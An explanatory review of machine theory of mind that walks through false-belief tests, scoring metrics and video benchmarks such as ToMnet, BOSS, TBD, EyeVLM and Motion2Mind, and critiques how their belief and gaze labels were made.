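# Machine theory of mind: inferring people's beliefs from video, and what the main benchmarks measure

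## What does it mean to infer a belief from video?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. Machine theory of mind is the attempt to give AI systems the same ability. In one branch, a system receives a video of people handling objects and has to output what one of them believes, such as where she thinks an object is. The usual motive is robotics. In *BOSS*, Duan, Yu and colleagues (2022) envisage robots working beside people in loud factories and restaurant kitchens, where talking doesn't help.

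Researchers have not agreed on what a machine theory of mind is. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, criticizes researchers for producing partial models of the ability without first defining it. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, found no standard set of tasks for comparing those models. The meaning of a score therefore depends on the particular test used.

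### Belief and its neighbours

In one scene, a woman puts an apple in a bag and leaves the room. While she is out, her partner moves the apple to a drawer. She comes back and walks towards the bag.

Suppose a woman in a video believes that an apple is in a bag. Her belief was true until her partner moved the apple to a drawer behind her. A belief can be true or false because it represents the world as being a certain way. She also wants the apple, and that desire may go unsatisfied, but it cannot be false. Her belief and desire together lead to a more specific intention to open the bag. If someone tells her about the drawer, she will turn round instead, still wanting the apple. Otherwise, she will find the bag empty and probably feel surprise, which is an emotion. The surprise will show on her face, but a viewer could not tell from her face alone that it is about an apple.

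Attention is the state most easily confused with belief on video, because a camera can more or less record it. The woman is looking at the bag, but she could look at a closed bag without any belief about what is inside, and she would still believe the apple was there if she looked at her phone instead.

The recording shows a walk, a head direction and a bag, but not the belief, and everything it shows fits just as well with a woman who wants her keys. Premack and Woodruff (1978), the psychologists whose article on chimpanzees launched the subject, used the word "theory" because nobody observes mental states directly, and a person who infers them can predict what others will do. Leslie (2000) called the fact that mental states can't be observed the "fundamental problem" of theory of mind, since it is hard to explain how a child learns about things that no one can see, hear or feel.

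### Why the test uses a false belief

Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a 14-year-old chimpanzee, four 30-second videotapes of a human actor trying to get bananas that were out of reach, and paused each tape near the end. Sarah then chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came from one problem, in which the actor had to unload cement blocks from a box.

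Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah had attributed to the actor a purpose and knowledge of how to achieve it. Every object appeared in every scene, so she could not have chosen the photographs simply by matching their objects to those on the tape. But the experiment did not rule out that she was completing a familiar sequence of events.

Commentators on the article, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw a more general difficulty. Bloom and German (2000) state it perhaps most clearly in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose the apple is still in the bag and an observer predicts that the woman will look there. The observer may have reasoned about her belief, or may simply know where the apple is and expect hungry people to go where the food is. While her belief is true, both methods give the same answer, so no number of such trials can show which one the observer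 used. Once the partner has moved the apple to the drawer, an observer who reasons about her belief will predict that she looks in the bag, while one who uses only the apple's location will predict the drawer.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner based a test for children on this reasoning in 1983. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it in 1985 to give it to children with autism, and their version, the Sally-Anne test, became the standard. Sally puts an object in her basket and goes out. Anne moves it to a box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks where she will look for it. Bloom and German report that four-year-olds tend to choose the basket, while younger children tend to choose the box, where the object is. The experimenter also asks where the object is now and where it was at the beginning, to check that the child has followed the story.

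A false-belief scene alone can't show that a system infers beliefs, because a system could pass Sally-Anne tests by always answering with the first place the object was. A true-belief control catches this. It is a matched scene in which the woman stays in the room and watches her partner move the apple, so the right answer is the drawer. A system that always answered with the apple's current location would pass the control but fail the original scene. To pass both, a system has to take some account of the woman's visual access, meaning whether she could see the move.

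Bloom and German do not want to abolish the false-belief task, though their article's title sounds more hostile than that. They argue that failing it shows little, because a child must also follow a story, remember two locations, understand the question and set aside what is plainly true. Three-year-olds also fail a version that doesn't involve beliefs, in which the experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene and asks what is in the photograph. Bloom and German give more weight to success, and say it would be "big news" if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed.

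The first half of this applies very well to machines, since a video system may fail because it never located the apple. The second half applies badly, because most of the systems in this field have trained on thousands of labelled examples of the test they take, while a child takes the Sally-Anne test without such practice. That training can teach a system a shortcut, which is a pattern in the data that yields correct answers without the ability the test is meant to measure.

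### Beliefs about beliefs

The woman's belief about the apple is a first-order belief, a belief about the world, while her partner's belief about her belief is a second-order belief. In the original scene, he correctly believes that she thinks the apple is in the bag.

Now suppose she watched him through the window and he did not notice. Both know the apple is in the drawer, so their first-order beliefs are true and identical. His second-order belief is now false because he still expects her to go to the bag. Questions about the apple's location alone would not reveal his mistake.

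Beliefs about beliefs can be nested further, as in "she knows that he thinks that she thinks." Premack and Woodruff guessed that about four steps are enough to make people uncomfortable. Yet people manage situations that seem to require an endless series. If he moves the apple in front of her and each sees the other watching, she knows where it is, he knows that she knows, she knows that he knows that she knows, and so on. Neither has to work through the series, because the apple's location is common ground, something that both know and know that they share. *Learning Triadic Belief Dynamics in Nonverbal Communication from Videos* (Fan, Qiu and colleagues, 2021), whose dataset is usually called TBD, represents common ground as a separate "common mind" alongside each person's own beliefs and each person's estimate of the other's. Common ground can arise through joint attention, in which two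 people attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other is doing so.

### From frames to labels

Machine-learning researchers treat this as supervised learning, in which a program adjusts itself to reproduce known answers. The input is a sequence of frames $x_1, \dots, x_T$. Each person $p$ has a label $y_{p,t}$ at each frame $t$, drawn from a fixed list. In the apple scene, the list might be "bag" and "drawer". In other datasets, the label is the object a person has in mind or the kind of change a belief has just undergone. The model is a function that outputs a probability for each label on the list. Training adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, so that the dataset's labels receive higher probability.

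Those labels are the ground truth, meaning the answers scored as correct in the benchmark. Anyone can check the label for an apple's location against the picture, but a label for a belief depends on someone's judgment, so it is less certain than the term "ground truth" suggests.

Researchers divide the labelled videos into a training set and a test set, on which they score the model. They usually also hold back a validation set for choices such as when to stop training. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so if frames from one clip are in both the training and test sets, a model can score well by recognising the clip. Keeping each clip within one set prevents that, but the same people and objects may still appear in both sets. If they do, the score is weak evidence of how well the model would handle new people or objects.

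### Reading a score

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of labels that the model gets right. It has to be compared with a baseline. One baseline is chance, the expected score from random guessing, which is 50% with two equally likely options and 3.7% in BOSS, where Duan and colleagues offer 27. A tougher one is the constant baseline, the score from always giving the same answer, usually the most frequent one.

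Suppose the apple scene has ten frames, with the apple in the bag during frames 1 to 4 and in the drawer from frame 5 onwards. The woman believes it is in the bag until frame 9, when her partner opens the drawer and shows her. The ground truth for her belief is therefore "bag" in frames 1 to 8 and "drawer" in frames 9 and 10. A program that always outputs "bag" would score 80% without processing the video.

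Macro F1 is a score designed to expose such programs. For each label $c$, precision $P_c$ is the share of the model's uses of that label that were correct, and recall $R_c$ is the share of the frames truly carrying the label that the model found. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro F1 is the plain average over all $K$ labels:

$$F1_c = \frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}, \qquad \text{macro F1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}F1_c$$

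A label that the model never predicts correctly contributes zero to macro F1, however rare the label is. For the program that always outputs "bag", precision on "bag" is 0.8 and recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. Its F1 on "drawer" is 0, so its macro F1, the average of the two, is 0.44. The table compares this program with one that always outputs the apple's real location and one that follows the woman's belief correctly except that it registers the change one frame late.

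| Program | Accuracy | F1, "bag" | F1, "drawer" | Macro F1 | Correct in frames 5–8 (false belief) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "bag" | 80% | 0.89 | 0 | 0.44 | 4 of 4 |
| Real location | 60% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0 of 4 |
| Belief, one frame late | 90% | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 4 of 4 |

The program that always gives the same answer has higher accuracy than the one that reports the real location, but lower macro F1. Neither program models the woman's mind. Macro F1 addresses the problem of rare labels, which is separate from the problem of shortcuts. The program that reports the real location is wrong only in frames where the woman's belief is false, so it can do very well on either score if a dataset contains few such frames.

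Researchers also use ablation, in which they remove one input or component and measure how the score changes. If a model scores the same without information about where people are looking, either it was not using gaze or it could get the same information from something else. Ablation is the closest thing to a direct check on how a model reaches its answers.

### Cartoons: "Who is Mistaken?"

In *Who is Mistaken?*, Eysenbach, Vondrick and Torralba (2016) made an early attempt to learn to recognise false beliefs from pictures. They first collected real video, including suspense films, but gave up because the characters' beliefs were so complex that labelling them at scale cost too much. Instead, they paid online workers to tell eight-frame stories in clip art. In one, a woman sits down just after someone has pulled her chair away. Other workers wrote a yes/no question about each frame, gave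 the true answer, and gave the answer each character would give. The researchers counted a character as mistaken if the character's answer differed from the true one.

This is a neat way to get ground truth for a belief, but the labels were noisy. Two workers labelled each scene, and they agreed on whether a character was mistaken 71.98% of the time. Eysenbach and colleagues kept only the clear cases. Only 23.65% of frames involved a mistaken character, so a program that always answered "nobody" would have been right about three-quarters of the time. They therefore resampled the data until half the examples contained a mistaken character, so that random guessing and always giving the same answer would each score 50%.

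The model centred each frame on the character's head, flipped the image so the character always faced left, and combined information from seven consecutive frames. These could include later frames, so the model had some hindsight. It scored 64.1% on identifying *who* is mistaken in a story and 67.5% on identifying *when* someone is mistaken.

The full model's scores are well above 50%, but simple baselines came close to them. A model given only one bit per frame, recording whether the character was present, scored 66.1% on the "when" question. Another, given only the identity of the clip-art character, scored 61.1% on the "who" question. In both cases, the gap between the baseline and the full model is smaller than the variation between random divisions of the data. In the full model's favour, neither baseline did well on both questions. The presence baseline scored only 54.1% on "who", and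 the identity baseline scored only 53.4% on "when".

The ablations are more encouraging, because they show that the model depended on which way a character was facing, a crude version of gaze. When Eysenbach and colleagues reversed that direction during training but not during testing, accuracy on the joint question (is this character mistaken in this frame?) fell from 66.6% to 54.5%. One error suggests how the model may have used this information. It marked a man as mistaken when he was not, and Eysenbach and colleagues suspect that it had learned to predict a mistake whenever someone acts behind a character's back. That is a sensible rule about visual access, but the model could apply it without representing what the man believes. Its output could not have expressed the content of his belief anyway, since it covered only whether someone was mistaken.

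### Grid worlds: ToMnet

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, took the opposite approach and replaced people with simple artificial agents. Their system, ToMnet, observes small neural networks that move around an 11-by-11 grid with walls and coloured objects. Each agent earns a reward for reaching a subgoal and then a favourite object. In the main false-belief experiment, an agent sees only the five-by-five patch of squares around it and relies on memory for the rest. When it steps on the subgoal, the four other objects occasionally swap places. If the swap happens outside its patch, the agent makes the same next move it would have made without the swap, based on where the objects used to be, roughly as in the example of the apple in the drawer.

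ToMnet receives the whole grid, including swaps the agent has missed, and has to predict what the agent will do. One part summarises the agent's behaviour in past episodes, another summarises the current episode so far, and a third combines both summaries with the present state of the grid. Rabinowitz and colleagues built a Sally-Anne test by steering agents away from a favourite object before a possible swap. ToMnet predicted that an agent would be much less likely to turn back after a swap it could see, and would carry on as before after one it could not. However, the predicted effect of a swap fell off too gradually with distance, so ToMnet overestimated how much distant swaps influenced the agents.

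Those are predictions about behaviour. To get explicit beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave the agents an extra output. At every step, and for every object $k$, an agent produces a probability $b_k(s)$ for each of 122 possibilities $s$: the 121 squares, plus "not on the grid". ToMnet must produce a matching distribution $\hat b_k(s)$ without access to the original, and training minimises the cross-entropy between them:

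$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{belief}} = -\sum_k \sum_s b_k(s)\,\log \hat b_k(s)$$

If an agent is certain that the blue object is on one particular square, the loss for that object is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that ToMnet gives to that square. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and spreading the probability evenly over all 122 options gives 4.80. The target is the agent's belief, so when the agent is wrong about the world, ToMnet gets a lower loss by predicting that false belief. After this training, ToMnet correctly predicted that agents with narrower views would hold more false beliefs.

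All of this depends on having $b_k$, which the researchers could copy from the agent at every step because they had built the agent to produce it. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that this belief output is an imperfect record of what drives the agent's actions, since it is only a readout from the same internal state and does not drive them itself. They also acknowledge that the method assumes access to others' hidden beliefs, which does not hold in the real world. The method also needs a lot of data. Mao and colleagues relay an objection from the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. An infant learning in the same way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

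The woman with the apple has no such output to copy, so a label for her belief has to come from somewhere else. Someone can ask her, but she will answer after the fact, and the question may make her wonder about the bag. An annotator can watch the recording and judge what she believes, but the label then depends on the annotator's own theory of mind. The experimenter can also stage the scene and derive the label from what she was in a position to see, but then a model that learns only to compute what she could see will match the label every time.

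## Which visible cues carry information about belief, and can machines read them?

To work out what the woman with the apple could see, a program has to start from pixels. It finds the people and objects in each frame, follows them from frame to frame, estimates where each person is looking, and records who saw which object where. A mistake at any step can make that record wrong.

### From pixels to a line of sight

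An object detector draws a bounding box, a rectangle, around each object it finds and usually labels the object's category. In BOSS, Duan and colleagues store the boxes as a grid with one row for each of the 27 objects on their list. Each row holds four numbers that give the edges of the object's box, or four zeros if the object is not in the frame.

A tracker has to work out which boxes in successive frames belong to the same object. The program in Yuan, Liu and colleagues' *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (2020) matches boxes by appearance and by whether the object could have moved that far between frames. When someone is holding an object, the program tracks the person instead, since a hand may hide the object. In recordings with 12 to 16 cups per scene, it located a cup correctly 98% of the time if nobody had handled the cup, but 82% after three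 interactions.

A pose estimator then marks keypoints on each body, such as the wrists, elbows and shoulders. Duan and colleagues use one called OpenPose, which gives 25 keypoints per person, and a second program, Gaze360, which estimates gaze as an arrow in three dimensions. To find what the arrow hits, let $\mathbf e$ be the position of the person's eyes, $\mathbf g$ the gaze direction (an arrow of length one) and $\mathbf o_i$ the position of object $i$. The angle between the gaze and the object is

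$$\theta_i = \arccos\frac{\mathbf g\cdot(\mathbf o_i-\mathbf e)}{\lVert \mathbf o_i-\mathbf e\rVert}$$

The program picks the object at the smallest angle from the line of gaze, if that angle is below some threshold and nothing blocks the view. Calculating the angle requires positions in three dimensions, but a bounding box is flat, so the program also has to measure or estimate depth. If the gaze estimate is off by 10 degrees, the line misses a target one metre away by about 18 centimetres, and on a crowded table it may land on a different object.

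### The last-seen table

Once the program knows who can see what, it can keep a table of where each person last saw each object. Write $\ell_p(i,t)$ for the entry of person $p$ and object $i$ at moment $t$:

$$\ell_p(i,t)=\begin{cases}\text{real location of } i & \text{if } p \text{ sees } i \text{ at } t\\ \ell_p(i,t-1) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the room with the apple also contains keys and a cup. Each cell in the table below lists the apple, the keys and the cup, in that order. The number in brackets is when the person last saw the object, and bold marks an entry that differs from the object's real location.

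| Moment | What happens | Real locations | Woman last saw | Partner last saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both watch the apple go into the bag | bag, table, shelf | bag (1), table (1), shelf (1) | bag (1), table (1), shelf (1) |
| 2 | She is out; he moves the apple to the drawer | drawer, table, shelf | **bag (1)**, table (1), shelf (1) | drawer (2), table (2), shelf (2) |
| 3 | She returns; bag and drawer are shut | drawer, table, shelf | **bag (1)**, table (3), shelf (3) | drawer (2), table (3), shelf (3) |
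| 4 | He is out; she puts the keys in her coat | drawer, coat, shelf | **bag (1)**, coat (4), shelf (4) | drawer (2), **table (3)**, shelf (3) |
| 5 | From the doorway, he sees her put the cup in the sink but cannot see the table | drawer, coat, sink | **bag (1)**, coat (4), sink (5) | drawer (2), **table (3)**, sink (5) |

By the end, she has a false belief about the apple and he has one about the keys. The program detects both by comparing each entry with the real location. It needs another rule for when she opens the bag and finds it empty, because she then stops believing the apple is there but doesn't learn where it is. For second-order beliefs, it must also record who saw whom. She knows he was out at moment 4, so she can expect him to look for the keys on the table.

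Yuan and colleagues built a system of this kind. It assumes that a person who goes out of view remembers whatever the camera could see at that moment. They tested it on 100 questions about single-camera recordings, some about where a person thinks an object is and others about which object to hand her. It answered 94% correctly when the person's belief was true and 93% when it was false, compared with 45% and 53% for random guessing. On 200 harder questions about the cup recordings, it answered 81% correctly, compared with 39% for guessing among cups of the same colour and material.

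Those are good scores for a system that does not use gaze. It would count someone who stood in the room with her back to the drawer as having seen the move. Presumably this caused few errors because the people in these recordings who missed a move were mostly out of the room at the time.

### Where the table goes wrong

The camera and the person view the room from different positions, so the contents of an open bag may be visible to the camera but hidden from the person, or the reverse. A program can correct for this only if it has a fairly good three-dimensional model of the room.

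Even knowing exactly where the woman looked would not show what she noticed. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. One set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times larger than the average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes a simulated traffic stop in which about 58% of police trainees and a third of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard. People can also attend to something without looking at it, as *Unequal allocation of overt and covert attention in Multiple Object Tracking* points out, so the woman might notice out of the corner of her eye that the drawer is closing.

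She could also hear the drawer from the hall, or guess where the apple is because her partner always puts fruit away. One of Yuan and colleagues' scenes requires an inference from appearance. Someone leaves a cup of noodles in a microwave, and a second person swaps it for another. When the owner comes back, he thinks the cup inside is his if the two look alike, but can tell it isn't if their colours differ. The system handles this case by comparing colours, but it cannot represent hearing or habit. It also cannot represent forgetting, because it assumes that a belief lasts until the person "gets information to the contrary".

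Some errors also do more damage than others. Suppose the woman stays in the room but faces away for the four seconds it takes to move the apple. At 30 frames per second, the program has 120 chances to wrongly decide that she saw the move. With a 1% error rate per frame and independent errors, the chance of at least one mistake is $1-0.99^{120}$, or 70%. One mistake overwrites "bag" with "drawer" and permanently erases her false belief from the table. Real errors are not independent, but a sensible program would still count a look only if it lasted several frames.

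### What each cue adds

In the table, gaze is evidence of how a belief arose. It can also be evidence of a belief someone already has, as when the woman comes back and looks at the bag. But she may only want her keys or be following her partner's gaze.

Pointing is more deliberate, since the person wants somebody else to attend to something, but it is easy to misread. Herbort, Krause and Kunde (2020), in *Perspective determines the production and interpretation of pointing gestures*, explain that people who point usually put the fingertip on the line between their eyes and the target, while observers at the side tend to extend the line of the arm. To test why the two differ, they had 24 women point and interpret pointing in virtual reality, doing each from the pointer's viewpoint and from the side. The viewpoint made a large difference, much larger than whether the women were pointing or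 interpreting.

The two lines can land far apart. If a woman points at a wall two metres away, her eyes might be 1.60 metres above the floor, her shoulder at 1.35 metres, and her fingertip 70 centimetres in front of her at 1.45 metres. The line from her eye through her fingertip then meets the wall at a height of 1.17 metres, and the line along her arm meets it at 1.64 metres. A program should therefore use the eye and the fingertip. Yuan and colleagues use keypoints on the arm in their single-camera recordings. This is the same mistake the side observer makes, though it matters less when the hand is almost touching the object.

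Posture shows roughly which part of the room a person can see, which is useful when the eyes are too small or blurred to read. Gestures can be more specific. Someone who mimes twisting a lid is probably asking for a jar or a bottle opener, but the gesture doesn't show where she thinks it is. The way a person moves may come closer to revealing a belief. According to *Development of visual perception of others' actions*, observers can tell from the way someone lifts a milk carton whether it is full. If someone braces for a heavy carton and it flies up in her hand, an observer could infer that she thought it was full.

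In all these cases, what we can infer about a person's beliefs from the cue depends on what the person wants. If the woman wants the apple, her walking to the bag is good evidence that she thinks the apple is there, but if she wants the bag itself, it is no evidence of where she thinks the apple is.

### How well machines follow gaze

A video-language model is a general model that takes video frames and text as input and answers in text. The main tests of whether such models can follow gaze give them one image at a time. In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) photographed a person at a table looking at one of two to four objects, and asked models which object the person was looking at. The setup is similar to the one in BOSS, where adding estimated gaze to the video generally lowered the accuracy of Duan and colleagues' baseline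 models.

With four objects to choose from, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 31%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. People scored 76% on a similar set of photographs. When the person in the picture kept his head still and moved only his eyes, GPT-5.2 chose the object his head was facing more often than the one he was looking at. Higher resolution did not help GPT-5.2, and people did well with the same small images.

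Gaze-LLE, a specialised model trained to find gaze targets, scored only 47% with four objects, although it matches human performance on GazeFollow, a standard benchmark of internet photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that head direction is often enough to find the target in such pictures. When they trained Gaze-LLE further on their own photographs, its accuracy on the pictures where the head and eyes point in different directions rose from 16% to 34%. They split the photographs at random, so the same few people and objects appear in training and testing, and the gain may not carry over to new people and objects.

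*Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison between general and specialised models. Its benchmark, EyeVLM, has two tasks. In gaze following, the model receives an image and a box around someone's head, and must give the coordinates of the point the person is looking at. In social gaze prediction, it must say whether one person is looking at another's face, whether two people are looking at each other, or whether they are looking at the same thing. Looking at the same thing is not enough for joint attention, which also requires each person to be aware of the other's looking.

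The table gives results on 1,000 images for gaze following and a balanced set of 1,000 examples for each social question. Distance is measured on an image scaled to one unit wide and one unit high. MTGS is a specialised gaze model. The last row is a constant baseline calculated from the balance of the examples.

| Model | Distance error | Angle error | F1, looking at a face | F1, looking at each other | F1, shared attention |
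|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTGS (specialised) | 0.096 | 11.0° | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.131 | 16.4° | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking | 0.164 | 22.4° | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.175 | 24.3° | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 0.183 | 25.1° | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.211 | 29.9° | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, fine-tuned | 0.107 | 14.2° | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
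| Always "yes" | n/a | n/a | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) closed most of the gap. It halved the small Qwen model's distance error, making it more accurate than Gemini but still less accurate than MTGS. *VL4Gaze* (2025), which contains 489,000 question-answer pairs about gaze, also found that large models perform poorly without training on the task.

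Wang and colleagues conclude that general models are much closer to specialised ones on social gaze than on gaze following. The F1 scores support this, but they make the models look better than they are. Half of the examples are positive, so a program that always answers "yes" scores 0.67. On shared attention, InternVL and the untrained small Qwen model fall below that, and even Gemini and ChatGPT are only slightly above it. The specialised system CSGaze (Madan, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) also does worse on shared gaze (F1 of 0.69 on its main dataset) than on mutual gaze (0.83).

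MTGS was as accurate as a human annotator on the full GazeFollow test, but this does not show that it can identify which of four neighbouring objects a person is looking at, because Gaze-LLE was nearly as accurate on that test and still did badly on Zhang and colleagues' photographs.

### Motion2Mind and the meaning of a gesture

*Mind the Motions* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can infer a mental state from a bodily cue. Its dataset, Motion2Mind, has 1,022 items covering 222 types of cue and 397 mental states. The four-second clips come from sitcoms, films and reality shows on YouTube.

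Lee and colleagues first used a video-language model to describe what each person's body was doing. They then discarded descriptions that did not resemble an entry in Joe Navarro's *The Dictionary of Body Language*, which lists 407 cues with about five possible meanings each. Annotators chose the meaning that best fitted the scene, or marked a cue "invalid" if it was clearly visible but did not indicate any mental state. A second annotator checked each choice.

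In the most relevant task, a model is given the clip, the dialogue and the cue, and must choose the mental state from four options. Clinical psychology students scored 81.3%, other graduate students 69.3%, and OpenAI's o1 62.5%, the highest score among the models with a consistent set of scores. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

On cues that had a meaning, o1 scored 64.9% and the non-experts 63.3%. On invalid cues, which had no meaning, o1 scored only 50.6%, while the non-experts scored 73.3% and the experts 86.3%. Qwen2.5 32B scored 30.0% on invalid cues, and the 3B version got none right. Lee and colleagues call reading meaning into such cues over-interpretation. In one example, o1 took a person's sitting forward as an intention to show empathy.

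The overall gap between people and models is probably smaller than it looks. The models' totals imply that about five in six of their items had a meaning, whereas the human totals fit a roughly even split. Reweighting the non-experts' scores to the models' mix gives about 65%, only slightly above o1's score. With this mix, a model also loses few points by never answering "invalid". Over-interpretation is still a fault, because a robot that reads a purpose into every shift of posture would be wrong much of the time.

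### Is a body-language dictionary valid ground truth?

Navarro spent 25 years as an FBI agent, and his publisher promises that the book will let readers "gauge anyone's true intentions". Lee and colleagues more modestly describe the book as a proxy and acknowledge its Western bias. They compared the cues it covers with those discussed in older works on nonverbal behaviour, but this comparison does not test whether Navarro's interpretations are correct.

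*Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli, 2023) rejects any dictionary of nonverbal behaviour, because most of that behaviour lacks the fairly stable meanings that words have. If a friend scowls when asked about the weather, she may dislike the weather, the question, or the person asking. Patterson and colleagues are not neutral, since Fridlund developed a rival theory in which facial displays are tools for influencing other people, but their evidence on lying doesn't depend on that theory.

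Lying is a useful test because it separates what people say from what they believe, and in an experiment the researcher knows which statements are lies. Patterson and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 50 cues, mostly nonverbal, each with results from more than six studies. Only 14 differed significantly between lies and truth, and the strongest was how direct, clear and personal the answers sounded. A US government review reported that people judge deception from behaviour with 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

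This evidence applies only partly to people who are working together, because a partner who points at a jar wants to be understood, while a liar tries to hide a belief. Observers can also read some things from movement quite well. *Development of visual perception of others' actions* reports that these include whether someone reaching for an object means to compete or cooperate. However, a dictionary of cues doesn't provide such judgments, which are about a particular action in a particular setting.

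Motion2Mind's annotators used the setting, and they agreed closely on 100 items (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). But they were choosing among meanings from the same book, so their agreement shows that the labels are consistent but doesn't establish that they are correct. In a separate test without video, large language models matched the book's meanings better than psychologists did. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have structured knowledge, and think the psychologists were hampered by the lack of context. The models may also have learned from a lot of popular writing about body language that the psychologists don't believe.

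A score on Motion2Mind is therefore best read as agreement with conventional interpretations of body language. This measure may suit sitcoms, whose actors want to be easy to read. But it is little evidence of whether a model can infer belief in the sense of the apple example, because the labels that Lee and colleagues class as beliefs, such as trust, doubt and certainty, mostly name an attitude but not what it is about. A model could correctly label the woman as certain without being able to tell where she thinks the apple is.

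## How were the belief labels in BOSS and TBD made?

Most labels in Motion2Mind name an attitude but not what it is about, whereas the labels in BOSS and TBD are about particular objects. The BOSS researchers had participants report what they had in mind, while the TBD researchers had other people judge this from video.

### The BOSS task

In BOSS, two people stand at separate tables, wearing noise-cancelling headphones that play white noise. One table holds things to work on, such as a magazine or a lemon, and the other holds tools. *Read My Mind* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a short companion paper on the same recordings, calls the person at the table of things to work on the demonstrator and the person at the tool table the predictor.

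Suppose the demonstrator gets the instruction "Circle the words on the magazine's cover". He needs a marker, which is on the predictor's table, but he can't ask for it because they can't hear each other. He picks up the magazine and perhaps draws circles over the cover with a finger. The predictor knows that he wants one of her tools but not which one. If the magazine first makes her think of scissors, she says "scissors" aloud. When she notices the circling, she says "marker" and picks it up.

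She might have worked it out without the circling, because some tools go much better with certain objects than with others. Duan and colleagues include a matrix showing how often people matched each tool with each object in the training data. *Explicit Modelling of Theory of Mind for Belief Prediction* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hammer, which is more likely to appear with nails than with a pizza.

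Duan and colleagues recorded ten pairs of people, five of friends and five of strangers, in 15 contexts. They report 900 videos and 347,490 frames. Of the videos, 300 are third-person views, and the rest show the scene from the participants' own viewpoints. Ten pairs and 15 contexts make 150 combinations, half the number of third-person videos, so each pair presumably did every context twice, perhaps swapping roles.

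At 30 frames per second, the 347,490 frames in BOSS amount to 3.2 hours of video. If that total counts three simultaneous views, the interactions themselves lasted only about 64 minutes.

Several published figures are wrong or don't fit together. Bortoletto and colleagues describe 900 third-person videos of 10 participants, but there were 300 interactions and 20 participants. A caption on Duan and colleagues' project page says "20 participant pairs", although the same page gives a total of 20 participants. *Read My Mind* gives an average sequence length of about 250 frames, but 347,490 frames divided by 900 videos is 386. There are 26 objects (15 to work on and 11 tools), but a model chooses among 27 labels. The extra label is probably for having no object in mind.

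### Saying the object aloud

Whenever the object a participant had in mind changed, they had to name the new one aloud. An annotator then matched the recorded speech to the video frames. If the predictor says "scissors" at frame 60 and "marker" at frame 150, her label is "scissors" for the first 90 frames and "marker" from then on. The headphones let both people speak without giving each other the answer.

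This design is clever because it can catch a wrong guess that doesn't show in the predictor's behaviour. The predictor may think of scissors without reaching for them or even looking at them, and an outside annotator couldn't tell.

People say a guess after they think of it, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge this reaction time. If the delay is half a second, or 15 frames, a 250-frame sequence with three changes of mind has 45 frames (18%) with out-of-date labels. A model that recognised each change immediately would be marked wrong on all of them. Shifting every label by the same amount would not fix this, because some people blurt out a guess and others wait until they are sure.

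Speaking may also alter the thoughts it is meant to reveal. Van Groenestijn, Raman and Kober (2024) faced the same problem in *Investigating Theory of Mind Capabilities in Multimodal Large Language Models*, when they asked 13 people to think aloud while moving objects around a simulated house. They cite research suggesting that thinking aloud doesn't necessarily affect people's thoughts or performance. They also note that asking people afterwards relies on memory and lets them rationalise what they did.

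That is only partly reassuring for BOSS, because its predictors have to name a single object rather than talk through their thoughts. A predictor might have only a vague idea that her partner wants something to draw with, and naming one object may make her settle on it.

Participants may not have treated their speech as a private report, either. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *HIINT*, reused BOSS with its soundtrack and noticed that people "kept repeating the objects they want to insist". Participants would have no reason to repeat a word if they were only reporting a change of mind, but they would if they were trying to get through to a partner. The headphones also would not have prevented partners from lip-reading.

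Kim and colleagues gave their own model this soundtrack, which includes the words the labels came from. They thought the audio contained little useful information. Even so, anyone using BOSS to test inference from nonverbal cues should leave the audio out.

Duan and colleagues blurred the participants' faces to protect their privacy. This helpfully hides the lips, but it also hides the eyes. Bortoletto and colleagues found faults in the gaze data and could not correct them, because a program can't estimate gaze from a blurred face. Kim and colleagues suspect that the blurring also worsened the performance of one of the models they tested. It also makes the spoken labels harder to check, since a second annotator can't see where the predictor was looking when she said "marker".

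### Is the object in mind a belief?

Duan and colleagues use "belief" for the object that a participant names, but not consistently. The full title of *Read My Mind* describes a dataset for "human belief prediction", but its abstract describes the same dataset as one for "intent prediction".

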